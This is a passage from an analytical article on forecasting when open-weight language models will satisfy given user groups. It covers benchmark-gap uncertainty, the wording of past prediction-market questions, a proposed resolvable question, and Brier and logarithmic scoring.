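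| Timing of the release that crosses | On time to six months late | November 2026 to May 2027 |
| Growth in performance demanded | 0 to 14 points a year | November 2026 to never |

Growth in demand is the input that matters most, and it has the least evidence behind it. Better benchmarks would reduce the uncertainty in the first two rows but not in the last. A forecaster with a limited budget should therefore spend it on measuring whether users' needs are rising, for example by collecting new requests from the same people every six months and running them on the same old model. If the old model's coverage falls, their needs are rising.

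The release row is there because a crossing can happen only when someone publishes a model. If the American chip rule delayed the next releases from Moonshot AI and other developers, users could get a good enough model six months later than the trend line predicts.

Errors can also combine. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap is 7.7 points, give or take about 3. With the smallest gap and growth of 19 points a year, the crossing comes in July 2026. With the largest gap and growth of 9 points a year, it comes in June 2027, or around the end of 2027 if the release is also six months late. A forecast for users with fixed needs should therefore have given a range spanning about a year and a half, with November 2026 as its central date. For users whose needs rise by 9 points a year or more, it could not have ruled out that the crossing never comes.

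### Other users, other thresholds

GPT-5.5 is a high threshold for people who mostly chat. The dates below use the same data and assume that each group was satisfied with the model named and that the group's needs stayed the same. In each of the two forecasts, the earlier date is based on growth of 14 points a year and the later date on growth of 9.

| Users | Model that satisfied them | Score | Open-weight crossing |
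|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat users | GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 129.4 | Reached by December 2024 (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Early users of coding agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | Reached in April 2026 (GLM-5.1) |
| Programmers in the main example | GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | Forecast: November 2026 to February 2027 |
| Users with the hardest work | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Forecast: February to July 2027 |

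Choosing a different group can move the date by more than two years, far more than any plausible error in the scores. The April 2026 crossing agrees with the earlier of RedMonk's two dates, which used new models from November 2025 as the threshold. The last forecast was probably too late, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index by November. An early crossing on one index is a reason to move that forecast earlier, though it doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

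### How earlier questions were worded

Forecasting sites have hosted questions about open models since at least 2023, and these questions show how much the answer depends on the wording. On the forecasting site Metaculus, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* for several years. The answer was No for 2024 and Yes for 2025. Metaculus annulled the 2026 question, so forecasts for that year didn't count.

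The Yes resolution for 2025 shows how loosely the word "frontier" can be interpreted. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight model at the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3, was almost ten points behind OpenAI's o1. The question evidently didn't require an open model to match the best closed one on such a measure. Someone who read only the question's headline could have forecast the technology well and still lost points on the question.

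A more precise question can become useless for a different reason. *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* is a question on a play-money prediction market about whether the best open-weight model will be within 7% of the best model on that science exam at the end of 2026. A gap of exactly 7% counts, but 7.1% doesn't. When the question was written, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 51.1.

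Kimi K3.1 Pro now scores 94.2% on this exam, according to the ITHome report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The maximum is 100%, so no closed model can lead it by more than 5.8 points. If the market accepts that score, it will resolve Yes whatever closed developers release in December. Yet in the same results, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Claude Opus 5.5 by more than 20 points on harder exam questions. A threshold for the score gap on one test stops being informative once both models approach the maximum.

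FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) asks whether an open-weight model will top a major leaderboard on at least 25% of the days in 2027. That threshold, 92 days, prevents a brief lead from deciding the result. But "a major leaderboard" is ambiguous if two leaderboards disagree, and the question is about matching closed models rather than satisfying users.

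Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an open-source model that ranks in the top 35* (2025) used a rank on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and a deadline in October 2025. A rank is easy to check, but it depends on how many other models come out. A model can drop from 30th to 40th while serving its users just as well. Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* instead used a fixed level of performance, with a deadline of 2027, and the answer was Yes. This is closer to a question about sufficiency, because the threshold stays the same when better models come out.

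Some predictions leave the threshold for success to judgement but describe near misses in advance. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* predicts that a major laboratory will return to open models to win over the US administration. It says OpenAI's gpt-oss wouldn't count by itself, because the model came out before the prediction and was a tier below the frontier. Readers can still disagree about what counts as "near-frontier", but the forecaster can't later claim gpt-oss as a success.

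Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) is a better example of how to word the question, though it isn't about open weights. It specifies the exam, the organisation that publishes the scores, the column of the table to use and the hour at which the site will check the result.

### A question that can be settled

The following question applies the same care to users' needs. The numbers in it are choices, and another forecaster could reasonably change them.

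| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Users | 200 people chosen at random from office staff who use AI every week, at companies with 50 to 500 employees |
| Tasks | 20 of each person's own recent requests, which developers never see |
| Pass mark | More than half of the people accept at least 18 of the model's 20 answers, without knowing which model wrote them |
| Price | At most $0.50 per request on average, at public prices |
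| Hardware | Any machine, including those of hosting companies |
| Deadline | Anyone can download the weights by December 31, 2027 |
| Judge | A named research group, which publishes the result by March 31, 2028 |

This question counts people, although "most" could also refer to requests or money. If failures were spread evenly, a model would need to answer about 87% of requests acceptably for half of the people to accept at least 18 of their 20 answers. If a few people had most of the failures, the model could pass with a lower percentage. The research group should also test the best closed model. If that fails too, a No means that AI in general isn't yet good enough for these users, not that open-weight models are behind.

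The price limit can change which model counts. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated in July that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on its tests and GLM-5.2 cost $0.32. On tasks like those, a limit of $0.50 would have excluded Kimi K3 and left GLM-5.2, which scores five points lower on Epoch AI's index. Office requests are usually shorter than benchmark tasks, so the same limit may be generous for them.

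A hardware limit would matter even more. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, according to IT之家, so a question limited to models that run on a personal computer would need a separate forecast.

The deadline is for publishing the weights because developers often sell access to a model first. SemiAnalysis gives July 27 as Kimi K3's release date, while Epoch AI's data give its launch date, July 16. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports a similar wait for the weights of the next model, which customers could use through Moonshot AI's paid interface from October 23. For that model, a question with an October 31 deadline would have had opposite answers depending on whether it counted paid access or published weights.

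Licences can cause disputes too. Under Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence, any company that offers the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement. Such a model counts under the question above because anyone can download the weights, but it might not count if the question asked about "open-source" models.

The choice of judge matters because results differ even on the same test. On HLE-Diamond, a set of expert exam questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 21.5 points in the results that ITHome reproduces and by 31 in Artificial Analysis' own tests. If the forecast set the largest allowed gap between those two figures, it would pass on the first set of results and fail on the second.

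A small pilot would connect this question to the index. Suppose a model with 157 points gave acceptable answers to 80% of users' requests, the users needed 90%, and the requests behaved like a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. By the formula for benchmark scores, the users would need a model about 8 points better, which would take roughly ten months at 10 points a year.

### Giving a probability and scoring it

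A forecaster should answer such a question with a probability. No pilot exists for the office-staff question, so this example uses a simpler one: will an open-weight model reach 170 points on Epoch AI's index by December 31, 2027? Epoch AI's trend line for the best models of any kind reaches that level at the start of 2027.

Kimi K3 had 157.3 points when its weights came out, so open-weight models have to gain 12.7 points in just over 17 months. The table gives the chance that they do so at three growth rates, allowing for the error in Kimi K3's score. The second column shows how much weight each rate gets, which is a judgement. The slowest rate is for the case where chip controls and safeguards against distillation work.

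| Growth, points a year | Weight | Points gained by the deadline | Chance of reaching 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 25% | 20.0 | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 14.3 | 86% |
| 7 | 25% | 10.0 | 4% |

Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives 69%. Kimi K3.1 Pro should raise that figure. If it matches Fable 5's 162.5 points on this index, as it did on the Progress Index, the same calculation from November 4 gives about 91%.

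The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 69% scores 0.10 if the answer is Yes and 0.48 if it is No, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The score rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 69% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting it and 0.26 from exaggerating to 90%.

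Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For a question with two possible answers, its baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the correct answer. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the correct answer scores 100. Metaculus averages the score over time, so a forecaster who becomes confident only on the last day gains little. It also publishes a peer score, which compares forecasters with one another.

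The Metaculus community earned a baseline score of 91.8 for 2024 on *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*. A steady forecast of about 94% for No would earn the same score. For 2025, the site at one point displayed 15%, apparently the community's forecast for Yes, and the answer was Yes. Holding that forecast throughout would have earned a Brier score of 0.72 and a baseline score of −174.

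One bad score doesn't show that a forecaster reasoned badly, since an event with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. Dborin's forecast of December 3, 2026, got the date wrong, but it gave no probability, so nobody can say how badly it failed. A forecaster can learn more from the same subject by giving probabilities for several deadlines. If the forecast starts again from Kimi K3's score, the three growth rates imply a 15% chance of reaching 170 points by June 30, 2027, 69% by the end of that year and 93% by June 30, 2028.

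The results should also change the weights on the growth rates. If an open-weight model reached 170 points by June 2027, the weight on growth of 14 points a year should rise from 25% to about 96%. If none had reached 170 by the end of 2027, the weight on growth of 7 points a year should rise from 25% to about 78%.
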